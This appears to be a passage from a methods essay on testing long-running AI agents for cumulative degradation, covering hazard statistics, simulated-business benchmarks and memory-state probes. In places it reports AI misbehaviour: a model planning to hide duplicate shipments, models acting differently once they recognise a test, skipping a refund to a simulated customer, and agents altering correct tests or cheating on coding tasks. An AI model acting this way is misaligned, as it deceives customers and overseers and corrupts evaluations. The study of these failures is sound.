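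Mixing runs with different hazards cannot make the overall hazard rise if each run's hazard is constant or falling. So if the overall hazard rises during a test in which the work stays equally hard, the hazard must be rising in at least some of the runs.

Even an experiment that records the exact step of each failure can have this problem. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or took the small reward, which ended the run. The agent gave in at the first step in 6.2% of the 84,540 runs, while the hazard over the remaining steps averaged well under 1% per step. But the runs covered eight models and 64 conditions, and some conditions told the agent to act as a child or to crave marshmallows. The most impulsive combinations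 of model and condition would drop out early, leaving the more patient ones in the later steps.

Bogdanov and colleagues deal with this by fitting a hazard model with separate terms for the step, the model and the experimental condition. A tester could do the same for the invoice agent by adding terms for the type of bill and whether the supplier is new. This adjusts only for recorded differences, however, so bills that look alike in the data but differ in difficulty would still distort the result.

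### What a second run of the same task reveals

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't settle whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. The log-logistic curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls. With a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, any within-task k equal to or greater than β produces exactly the same curve. If β is 0.8, the hazard could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and more data of the same kind would not tell these apart. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the usual Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. This is close to the values that Ord had taken as evidence of a falling hazard.

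The remedy is to run each task at least twice. In the mixture in the table above, an easy task succeeds in 82% of 20-cycle runs and a hard one in 12%. Two such runs both succeed for 67% of easy tasks and 1.5% of hard ones, or 34% on average. The same share of single runs last 40 cycles, because when each task's hazard is constant, two short runs carry the same total risk as one run twice as long, however much the tasks differ.

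If the hazard grows by 2% a cycle instead, two runs of 20 cycles both succeed 31% of the time, but a single run of 40 succeeds 27% of the time. The long run does worse because it includes later, riskier cycles that the short runs never reach. If the hazard fell with each cycle, the long run would do better than the pair.

Zhao turns this into a way to estimate k. Suppose a task of difficulty Z has a chance of success of exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ), which equals the chance that one run succeeds at a length of 2^(1/k) × t. The tester finds the rate at which pairs succeed at one length, then looks for the longer length at which single runs succeed equally often. The ratio between the two lengths gives k. In the example with β = 0.8, the results at the length where half of single runs succeed would be:

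| Hazard within a task | Single runs with the same success rate as pairs | Both runs succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 2.4 times as long | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 2 times as long | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 1.4 times as long | 43% |

A higher figure in the last column means runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the tasks must differ a lot. Large differences between tasks flatten the overall curve, so for it to fall as steeply as it does, the hazard within each task must be rising. The gap between a constant hazard and k = 2 is only seven percentage points, so the test needs many tasks.

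### What the METR data show

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's results, both of which include repeated runs. None of the main analyses found clear evidence that any model's hazard falls within a task. In the older release, the estimates of k for the five strongest models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, ranged from 2.3 to 4.1. The estimate for GPT-5 was 3.3, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 8. All five intervals were entirely above 1, which points to a rising hazard.

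The results from the newer release are less clear. With all the tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had a k clearly above 1. But METR had timed people on only some of the tasks and had estimated the human time for the others. When Zhao kept only the timed tasks, none of the ten models had a k clearly above 1. With fewer tasks, the estimates are less precise, but the typical estimate also moved closer to 1.

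These results depend on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. The runs of a task must be independent. If an overloaded server makes two runs fail together, the tasks will seem to differ more than they do, and k will come out too high. For the older release, the estimates above therefore use only pairs of runs from different batches, but this doesn't protect against a fault that affects every batch. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and METR must not have repeated tasks more often because of their results. In a worked example, extra runs of hard tasks made a constant hazard look like a slightly falling one. For a similar reason, testers should not drop the tasks that every model or no model solves.

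The assumption most relevant to build-up is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, and a task that takes a person twice as long may contain more than twice as many chances for an agent to go wrong. That would also make k greater than 1, even if the agent's early actions did not affect what happened later. Zhao concludes that METR's data fit both explanations and that only experiments on one task at several lengths can decide between them. The agents also started each METR task fresh, so even a clear answer would not apply to damage that passes from one session to the next.

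### Lengthening the same kind of task

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) controlled task length directly. It tested nine models on four artificial tasks, such as tracking several account balances or applying a series of edits to a short string. Tasks ranged from 2 to 32 steps, and the steps within each task were similar. In the task closest to real agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain of nodes by calling a tool at each one to find the next.

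Results at different lengths allow a simple check, even without pairing runs. If hazards are constant or falling, success at double the length can't be lower than the square of success at the original length, and a mixture of easy and hard cases can only raise it. Four of Mittal's models on the chain task illustrate this:

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Lowest success at 16 steps without a rising hazard | Actual success at 16 steps |
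| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |

The results for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are far lower than a constant hazard would produce. GPT-4o-mini passes this check but fails an earlier one, since it always succeeded at 4 steps but only 20% of the time at 8. The published rates look like multiples of 1/15, which suggests that each comes from about 15 runs, so DeepSeek-V3's shortfall could be chance. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at 4, which remains unexplained.

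The chance of failure per step seems to grow on this task, but something other than build-up could be the cause. The agent may plan worse when it knows the chain is longer, which would affect the run from its first step. To rule this out, a tester could give the agent the same 16-step job every time, stop some runs after 8 steps and check whether the work so far is correct.

Mittal also varied how much of the history was kept in the model's context. In the ordinary version, the instructions arrived one at a time and the full conversation stayed in context. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. With a shortened history and some information carried forward, each doubling cut the odds by about 50%. When all the instructions arrived in a single message, success was lower overall than in the ordinary version, but each doubling cut the odds by a similar amount,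 about 33%.

Cutting the history made these models worse, but that doesn't establish Mittal's conclusion that the number of steps drives the decline and the length of the context does not. A shorter history also removes information the model may need, so the comparison can't show that a long history is harmless. The single-message version is more informative about build-up, because the model declined at a similar rate without any earlier turns of its own to build on. At least part of the decline may therefore come from having more operations to get right.

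The tested models are old by current standards. They include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several versions of Llama 3, so the rates are weak evidence of how today's best agents would do. The method of comparing lengths is still useful.

### Errors that stay wrong

Mittal found that average accuracy per step on long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and took this as evidence of a rising hazard. But the same runs rarely recovered after their first error. If a wrong balance stays wrong, every later step that uses it counts as an error too, and accuracy falls even if the chance of a new mistake never changes.

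Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers. Over 30 steps, its average accuracy would fall from 76% in the first third to 27% in the last, even though the chance of a first mistake never rose. To detect a rise in that chance, the tester has to take only the runs with no error so far and measure what share go wrong at the next step. Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem in their running-total experiment by marking each addition against the model's own previous total.

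A tester also has to decide whether to record when the fault occurred or when the failure became visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the cause of failure in 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the typical gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. Someone who recorded only the visible failures would see them bunched towards the end and might think that the agents had degraded. A tester can't estimate a hazard rate from these figures, because the sample contains no successful runs.

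In the Hartley case, the agent spoiled its note in week 7 and paid the bill in week 12. If the tester dates failures by the payment, the hazard may be low for weeks and then jump. If the tester dates them by the spoiled note, the hazard may be constant, with the same small risk each time the agent shortens its file. Both curves would be correct, but the payment curve shows when the company loses money, while the note curve shows when an inspection could first find the damage.

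Runs can also become long because they are going badly. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If the tester groups runs by how long they lasted, the long ones will have a high failure rate because failures made them long. The tester should instead group runs by their planned length or follow every run from its start.

### A projection that mixes unlike agents

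Mixing can affect a forecast as well as a hazard rate. Mittal's projections for longer tasks do not follow from the reported average reliability of 0.61 per step, although Mittal says they do. At that reliability, an agent's chance of completing 8 steps would be about 0.02 (0.61⁸), but the published projection is 0.42. At 100 steps, the chance would be practically zero, but the projection is 0.24.

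The paper doesn't explain the gap, but averaging over unlike cases would account for it. The last column below shows the result if 40% of the combinations of model and task had a per-step reliability of 0.995 and the other 60% had 0.35, which still averages 0.61. The values come from projecting the two groups separately at each length and then averaging the results.

| Steps | Published projection | 0.61 to the power of the number of steps | Average of two unlike groups |
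| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 0.36 | under 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.33 | under 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.30 | under 0.001 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.24 | under 0.001 | 0.24 |

Two invented groups come close to the published figures, so a real mixture of 36 combinations could easily match them. The reliability per step that would produce each published figure also rises with length, from 0.90 at 8 steps to 0.99 at 100. This rise doesn't require any single agent in the study to have improved, because the weak combinations have stopped contributing to the average.

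A company could badly misread such a projection. In the two-group example, the good agents finish about 61% of 100-step jobs and the bad ones finish none, yet the projected figure of 0.24 suggests that the company's agent will finish about a quarter. The company needs to know which group its own agent is in, and it can't learn that from the average.

### When the later work is harder

Serval's ledger experiment measured the hazard directly and shows how to check whether harder work caused a rise. It tracked when Qwen3-8B first misjudged whether it had seen a record's code before. A step was at risk if the model reached it without an earlier error of this kind. The model made its first such error in 7 of 3,713 at-risk steps before step 200 and in 12 of 1,063 after it, so the hazard rose from about 0.2% to 1.1% per step.

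Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the hazard had been constant, a difference this large would occur only about once in 7,000 experiments. That calculation treats the steps as independent, which they are not, since some runs may be more prone to error than others. To account for this, Serval also resampled whole runs, counting every error, and the rate after step 200 was still about nine times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 5 to 22. Serval found a similar rise on a second machine.

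But some of the later work was harder, because a code can repeat after 150 or 300 steps only once the run is that long, and the model often missed these distant repeats. It did not get worse at spotting codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps, which appeared throughout the run. It missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. The rest of the rise in errors came from the model increasingly mistaking new codes for old ones, which is a better candidate for cumulative degradation.

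A less reliable agent may not last long enough for such a comparison. When Serval ran the test on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, so many runs had failed by step 200 that only 56 steps at risk remained after it. The measured hazard rose from 0.8% before step 200 to 1.8% after, but with so few steps the difference could easily be chance. Starting with more copies would help, as would continuing each run after its first error and counting every new mistake.

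For the invoice agent, the tester can do the equivalent check by sorting the bills by type and calculating the hazard for each type in the early and late weeks. If the overall hazard rises only because disputed bills have become more common, the hazard within each type will stay flat. If the hazard also rises for routine bills from familiar suppliers, harder work becomes a less likely explanation. The routine bills may still have changed in some way nobody recorded. The tester can rule this out by giving the same bills to copies of the agent with old notes and copies with new notes.

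## Building a long test and shortening it

To compare a copy of an agent that has old notes with one that has new notes, a tester first has to produce the old notes by running an agent through weeks or months of work under controlled conditions. The tester has to write the stream of work, meaning the sequence of tasks, messages and events the agent will meet, and usually has to compress it, because few companies can wait half a year for a result. Simulated businesses are the best-known tests of this kind, and an early one ran into many of the difficulties.

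### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and restock. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week. The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes in three kinds of memory store. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours.

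Each job was easy, yet every model had runs that collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried once, but in one run it sold nothing. The collapses usually began when the agent tried to restock on the morning of a delivery date given in a supplier's email, and the goods arrived later that day. Instead of checking again, the agent treated the failed restocking as a crisis. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, found that it was still paying the $2 fee, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old email and started selling again.

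Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, although its context window had filled up after 51. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a longer window. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input alone can't explain the collapses. Memory limits could still have contributed. Once the window is full, the harness drops the oldest messages, and the agent may not need the lost information until weeks later.

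It isn't clear that these agents degraded before they collapsed. An agent could be just as likely to misread a delivery date early in a run as late in it, with the accumulated messages only keeping it wrong afterwards. To find out, a tester would have to give the same delivery to a fresh agent.

### Simulated businesses in 2026

The current version runs for a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to Andon Labs' own description, *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds suppliers that overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest reported score, $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. The gap between the top two is smaller than the margin of about $1,100 that Andon Labs gives for Astra, so their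 order could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of degradation. This is good evidence that they don't collapse as models did in 2025, but they may have other faults that the bank balance doesn't show. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. A note like that can lead to misconduct in every later session while raising the score.

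An agent's business can also fail without the agent getting worse. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, and reports only the longest-lasting run for each model. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed all 180 days, Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130, and the others lasted 58 to 73. A shop that loses the same amount every day will eventually run out of money, even if its manager is no worse on day 60 than on day 1. To distinguish steady losses from a decline in the agent, a tester could hand the shop as it stood on day 50, with its stock and debts, to a fresh copy of the agent.

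Some agents improve over a simulated year. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run several online shops for 365 simulated days, found that Qwen3.8-Max-Preview got lower prices from its suppliers as it placed repeat orders.

### Writing the stream of work

The tester must first decide which cycle to count. For the invoice agent, half a year of work is 1,300 sessions. The tester should also control the calendar. The original Vending-Bench capped the number of messages and let the agent choose when to move to the next day, so runs ended on different dates and the averages for late days covered only the runs that got that far.

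Next, the tester needs a record of real work, such as three months of bills, orders and emails. Suppose it shows that 80% of sessions contain only routine bills, 16% contain a problem such as a missing order number, and 4% contain a bill above £5,000. The test would then have 1,040 routine sessions, 208 with a problem and 52 with a large bill.

Records cover only what the existing arrangements allowed to happen. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes a real café that Andon Labs lets an agent run. The agent concluded that the opening hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never opened at other times. Similarly, if the finance manager has always handled disputed bills personally, the agent's records will contain none. The tester should ask what people currently keep away from the agent and whether that will continue.

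Three months of records may also miss events that happen once a year. The tester has to add these by hand, using past incidents and the experience of the accounts staff. For the invoice agent, these events might include a fraudulent change of bank details, a supplier that splits one charge into two bills of £4,900, and a week when the manager is away. E-Commerce Bench similarly takes its products and suppliers from a real platform and adds a calendar of promotions, natural disasters and supply problems.

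Sessions should run in an order that puts causes before their effects, so an approval has to arrive before the bill it covers. Seasonal patterns should also stay in place, unless the tester is shuffling the sessions to study the effect of order. An aircraft rig can repeat one block of loads many times, but an agent that sees the same bill again should reject it as a duplicate. Each block therefore needs new bills, with the same mix of easy and hard ones.

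The tester should define failure before the first run, if possible in a form that software can check. For the invoice agent, software can compare every payment above £5,000 with the list of approvals. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a tester can learn little from final results alone about why an agent failed, so the tester should also record the session in which the fault began.

A run should continue past the first failure, because what follows shows whether the agent recovers. It should stop at the planned end, at a spending limit, or when the agent is plainly stuck. In one Vending-Bench run, o3-mini typed its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them worked. The tester should record why each run stopped, to distinguish runs where the agent used up its budget repeating itself without making progress from runs that a server fault cut short. Discarding both kinds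 would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

The log should hold everything needed to reconstruct a decision: the exact text the model saw, its notes before and after each session, every tool call and its result, and the versions of the model and harness. Andon Labs, for example, counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Nobody could apply that definition using only the emails the agent sent. Copies of the notes also let the tester restart the agent from any session.

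### Ways to shorten the test

A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so a full-length test of a simple agent may be affordable. Agents that use slow tools, deal with real people or work through large files can take far longer to test. The table lists five ways to shorten a test and pairs them with fatigue tests. These pairings are a proposal, and each depends on an assumption the tester needs to check.

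| Shortcut | Fatigue-test counterpart | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip idle time | Apply one flight after another, with no time on the ground | Nothing important changes while the agent waits |
| Drop harmless sessions | Leave out loads too small to do damage | The dropped sessions would not have affected later ones |
| Raise the dose of demanding sessions | Increase the load | The agent fails in the same ways, only sooner |
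| Start from a long history | Test a structure retired from service | The agent would have built up a similar history itself |
| Plant a fault | Cut a notch in a specimen | The agent treats the planted fault like one of its own |

Skipping idle time is usually the safest way to shorten a long test, but an agent's notes can go out of date while it waits. If a simulated month passes between two sessions, the manager may have left or an approval may have expired. The tester should move the date forward and make those changes in the simulated environment.

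A test that drops routine sessions can miss failures, because a routine bill that may do no harm itself still leaves a note in the agent's file. The AgingBench results show that similar notes can crowd out the right one, and a file full of routine entries makes an agent shorten its notes, as the invoice agent did in week 7 of the Hartley example. One remedy is to keep all 260 demanding sessions, run only a quarter of the 1,040 routine ones, and insert the notes that the skipped sessions would have left, copied from a full-length run. This reduces the test from 1,300 sessions to 520.

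Increasing the load on an agent takes more care. An engineer who overloads a metal part can use a stress-life curve to convert the result back to normal loads, but no such curve exists for an agent handling disputed bills. The effect can also be unpredictable. In Backlund and Petersson's experiments with GPT-4o mini, every run ended within 100 simulated days when they raised the daily fee from $2 to $5. When they removed the fee, the agent did not sell more and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. An overloaded invoice agent might also become more careful and ask about everything, much as the strength tests made the Comet's prototype cabin more resistant to fatigue. Making demanding sessions more frequent is safer than making each one harder, because the agent then meets only problems that occur in real work.

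A tester can skip the early months by starting from an existing long history. Petersson describes copying a real agent's accumulated history at a chosen moment and continuing in simulation. Andon Labs did this after a radio station run by Gemini played a Nazi marching song that a listener had requested. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Such replays show how a model behaves from one starting point, but not how often an agent would reach that point or how it would behave with a different past. The tester should also use a history written by the model and harness being tested, since a different model may keep different notes.

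A planted fault saves even more time because the tester doesn't have to wait for the agent to make a mistake. Serval changed one number in a ledger, and the model carried on counting from the wrong value. The main risk is that the fault looks artificial. Engineers have a similar problem with notches, which are blunter than real cracks, so they first load the notched piece repeatedly until a sharp crack grows from the notch. After planting the fault, a tester can likewise let the agent work for several sessions and rewrite its notes at least once before starting to count.

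### Checking that the short test fails in the same way

After a fatigue test, engineers examine the broken surfaces to see where the crack started. If a part always cracks at a rivet hole in service but cracks at a weld in the accelerated test, the test has measured the wrong failure, even if the lifetimes seem plausible.

For an agent, this means running some full-length tests alongside the short ones and comparing what caused the first failure in each run. In the invented results below, each version of the test produced 20 first failures.

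| Cause of the first unapproved payment | Full-length test | Short test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval shortened in the notes | 13 | 5 |
| Split charge not recognised | 4 | 3 |
| Instruction lost when one busy session was compacted | 3 | 12 |

The short test produces just as many failures, but mostly of a different kind. A gap as large as the one in the last row would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. The failures probably differ because the tester packed too many bills into each session, which made the harness compact the context more often. Spreading the same bills over more sessions might fix this.

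The timing should match as well. If the short test compresses the work by a factor c, the survival curves should satisfy

S(full, n) = S(short, n/c)

When 520 sessions represent 1,300, the compression factor c is 2.5. If 10% of full-length runs have failed by session 250, about 10% of short runs should have failed by session 100. Suppose they have, but the short runs reach 40% failed at session 250 instead of session 400, while full-length runs reach it at session 1,000. The compression factor has risen to 4, so the short test speeds up late failures more than early ones. Multiplying the short runs' lifetimes by 2.5 would make the agent seem to wear out sooner than it does.

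The tester should also trace some failures back to the notes suspected of causing them. If deleting a suspect note restores the right behaviour in the full-length test, deleting the corresponding note should also restore it in the short one. All these checks apply only to the model and harness tested, and may need repeating after an upgrade to either.

### A false £50,000 limit

Suppose the tester wants to know what happens if the invoice agent's notes contain the wrong payment limit. The harness still loads the correct £5,000 rule at the start of every session. On the first day, the tester adds the line "Bills above £50,000 need approval" to the notes of half the copies of the agent. The other copies get the same line with the correct figure of £5,000. Both groups receive the same bills and differ only in the figure in their notes.

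Only some bills can reveal the fault.

| Bill | Agent that follows the rule | Agent that follows the false note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £4,800 | Pays | Pays |
| £7,200 | Asks | Pays |
| £62,000 | Asks | Asks |

The small and large bills are still useful. An agent that pays £62,000 without asking has some other fault, and one that starts asking about £4,800 may have noticed the contradiction and become too cautious.

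After each session, software checks whether the false figure is still in the notes, whether the agent has copied it elsewhere, and whether the agent has made an unapproved payment. The simulated manager answers requests about particular bills but never mentions the limit, so any correction comes from the agent. If the agent spots the error in session 3 and deletes it, the tester should treat that as a result and not plant the error again.

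In this stream, one session in 25 contains a bill above £5,000, which is about ten in the first 250 sessions. If nearly all of these are below £50,000, and the agent wrongly pays one in ten of them, about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of the faulty copies will make at least one unapproved payment within five weeks. This assumes the same chance for each bill, but one wrong payment may make the next more likely, because the agent can treat it as a precedent.

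The result shows how dangerous the false note is once it exists, but not how often the agent would write one. If other evidence suggested that 2% of agents write such a note within six months, and 65% of those then made an unapproved payment, the overall risk would be 1.3%.

A more direct test for cumulative degradation is to plant the same line in session 600 of another set of runs. If the line leads to more wrong payments than it did when planted on the first day, with the same bills following it, something in the older notes has made the agent less likely to catch the error. For example, the agent might miss the contradiction in a crowded file, or a long list of past approvals might make a high limit look normal.

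### How a long test can mislead

A stream with the wrong mix of session types gives the wrong failure rate, even if each session is realistic. Reporting failures separately for each type helps a company with fewer disputed bills adjust the total. The adjustment is only approximate when damage builds up, because one type of session can affect how the agent handles another.

The agent may also recognise the test. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled details of the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods, although Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. Recognising the test can also make an agent careless. The earlier Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the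 customer was simulated.

Other evidence shows that test awareness can change behaviour a great deal. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 barely changed. This was a quick experiment on one task. Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about the direction or size of the effect.

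In a long test, an agent may change its behaviour because it has recognised that it is being tested, and this can look like degradation. If the agent works out in session 200 that its suppliers are simulated and writes this down, it will read the note in every later session. The tester should search the notes and reasoning for such remarks and compare behaviour before and after the first one. Adding peralice's line to some runs would show how sensitive the agent is to it. Using unpublished streams and real histories helps reduce recognition. Petersson reports that agents showed much less awareness of being tested in copies of real deployments, especially in the first few turns.

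Simulated people can drift as well. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), the tested model runs one coffee roaster for 90 simulated days while a fixed model runs the five other firms, so every tested model starts with the same trading partners. But those partners are agents too, and they can change as their own histories grow. If a simulated finance manager begins with careful approvals and after 300 requests replies only "fine, as usual", the invoice agent's notes will become vaguer even if the agent itself has not drifted. The tester can avoid this by scripting the important approvals and restarting the manager for each message with a short list of current facts. Resending some of the week 1 requests in week 20 will show whether the manager's answers have changed.

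Finally, a person or a model has to grade the run. A model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a year of Vending-Bench 2, so even a grader with a two-million-token context window could read only 2% to 3% of it at once. People can read it in stages, but they get tired. A grader that sees one session at a time would miss the link between the Hartley note in week 7 and the payment in week 12. A better method is to start from each large payment and give the grader every message and note about the supplier who received it.

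Graders can also create a false trend. If a grader catches 90% of failures in the early weeks but only 60% in the later ones, when the records are longer, an agent with a constant failure rate would appear to fail a third less often. The tester can measure such a drop in detection by inserting known failures throughout the transcripts, hiding the session numbers and presenting the sessions in random order.

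A surprising grade needs checking against the actual files and payments. When peralice's graders flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice first suspected a bug in the graders because the model's account of its work seemed honest, but the code showed that the graders were right. Automated graders can still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues warn that they may rely on the same assumptions about good progress as the signals used to train the agents. An agent trained to produce tidy status reports could then score well for them while its notes get worse.

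## Measuring change with fixed probes and saved memory states

During a long test, the tester can save a copy of the invoice agent's notes every week, then compare how the agent handles the same bills with each copy. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study safety failures, after a preliminary trial showed that a record of failures over time is not enough.

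### The Enron mailbox

In the trial, an agent answered 1,867 emails dated January 2000 to August 2001 from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. The researchers counted a violation whenever a reply contained unsafe content, such as someone's private details or a promise the agent had no authority to make. The total rose throughout, both for this agent and for a copy with no memory, as Enron approached collapse and its emails became more numerous and more sensitive. The rise alone therefore didn't show that the agent was becoming less safe as its memory filled.

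A running total can only go up, so it would have risen even if the emails had stayed the same. Agents with memory committed more violations than those without it, but the curves could not show whether this effect grew as more emails went into memory.

Scores on ordinary tasks can mislead in the same way. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-examined standard tests of web-browsing agents in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. In some groups of tasks, an agent with no memory passed about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after number 150, because the easier tasks came first. Evaluators could easily mistake the same decline in an agent with memory for degradation.

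### The protocol

To separate the effect of memory from changes in the work, Al-Tawaha and colleagues used fixed probes and saved memory states:

1. Start with an empty memory and replay the first part of the stream, such as the first 200 emails.
2. Save a copy of the memory.
3. Give the agent a fixed set of probes with that memory. It can read the memory, but nothing from the probes goes into it.
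4. Give the same probes to the same model, with the same settings but no memory.
5. Count a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.
6. Start again with a longer part of the stream.

The violation rate at each length is the number of memory-induced violations divided by the number of probes. Suppose the tester runs 40 probes on the invoice agent with its notes from session 600, and the agent makes 11 unapproved payments. A copy without notes makes 3 of the same payments, and nothing in the notes explains 2 of the others. That leaves 6 memory-induced violations, or 15%. If the notes from session 50 led to only 2 memory-induced violations, or 5%, the rate has tripled, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

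As in the duplicate-bill example, an agent can be worse than it used to be but still better than a copy without memory, so the tester needs to compare it with both that copy and its own earliest saved state. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, found this pattern when they repeated one probe throughout a sequence of about 100 other tasks. They measured the probe score before the agent had any experience and again after a short warm-up on helpful tasks. In a code-writing test, they then gave a simple retrieval agent mostly tasks that tended to interfere with the probe. Its later scores averaged 5 points above the score with no experience but 15 points below the score after the warm-up.

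Each probe needs several replies with memory and several without. If the invoice agent wrongly pays a bill 10% of the time regardless of its notes, then 9% of pairs of single replies (0.1 × 0.9) show an unsafe payment with notes and a safe response without them. Requiring a matching note removes some of these false results, and repeating each probe reduces their effect.

The tester also needs to replay the stream more than once, since the same stream can produce different notes. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 with a memory method called ReasoningBank. Repeating the probes on a single saved state would miss this variation.

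For the invoice agent, the saved state should include the payment spreadsheet, the supplier database and the simulated date, because faults can occur there as well as in the notes. The agent may write to its files while it handles a probe, so the tester should run each probe on a fresh copy of the saved state and delete the copy afterwards.

### Violation rates as memory grows

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory architectures at checkpoints every 200 messages, using 40 probes each time. They used Enron mailboxes and two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office.

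Violation rates usually rose as the memory grew. On the synthetic streams, they reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for architectures that searched widely through a long history, but often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for an architecture that supplied only the most recent messages. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, about 0.05 to 0.15, but the trend and the ranking of the architectures were similar.

A wider search can retrieve information about another person or an earlier situation. Summaries add to this risk by merging details from separate messages. In one example, the agent's memory combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for "European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Both original emails were correct, but neither was about the third employee.

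Keeping only recent messages limits this risk, but the agent then forgets older information it needs. With this limit, the invoice agent would have lost the misleading Hartley note before week 12, along with any genuine approval from the same period.

The memory system that works best after a few weeks may not be the best later. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) found that a memory limited to a fixed size did best after three weeks of simulated email and chat. By nine weeks, its accuracy on the earliest material had fallen from 96% to 72%, while a memory that linked each claim to its source had reached 90%.

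Some damage develops so early that a first checkpoint at 200 messages would miss its growth. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents repair software tests that needed updating and keep notes on how they did it. They then gave the agents broken security features with correct tests that caught the fault. In 3% of runs without notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the correct test so that it no longer caught the fault. This rose to 54% with notes from one repair session and 82% with notes from ten. A tester should therefore save the memory after the first session as well as at regular intervals.

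The effect also varies between models. In another experiment with notes from the same kind of repair work, Liang and colleagues used coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's rate only from 18% to 19%.

### Hard probes and an overzealous judge

For the 40 probes in the office experiments, Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose messages that had caused at least one architecture to commit a violation in a pilot run. A random sample of messages showed the same upward trend at lower rates. A rate of 0.4 on the chosen probes therefore does not mean that 40% of everyday replies are unsafe.

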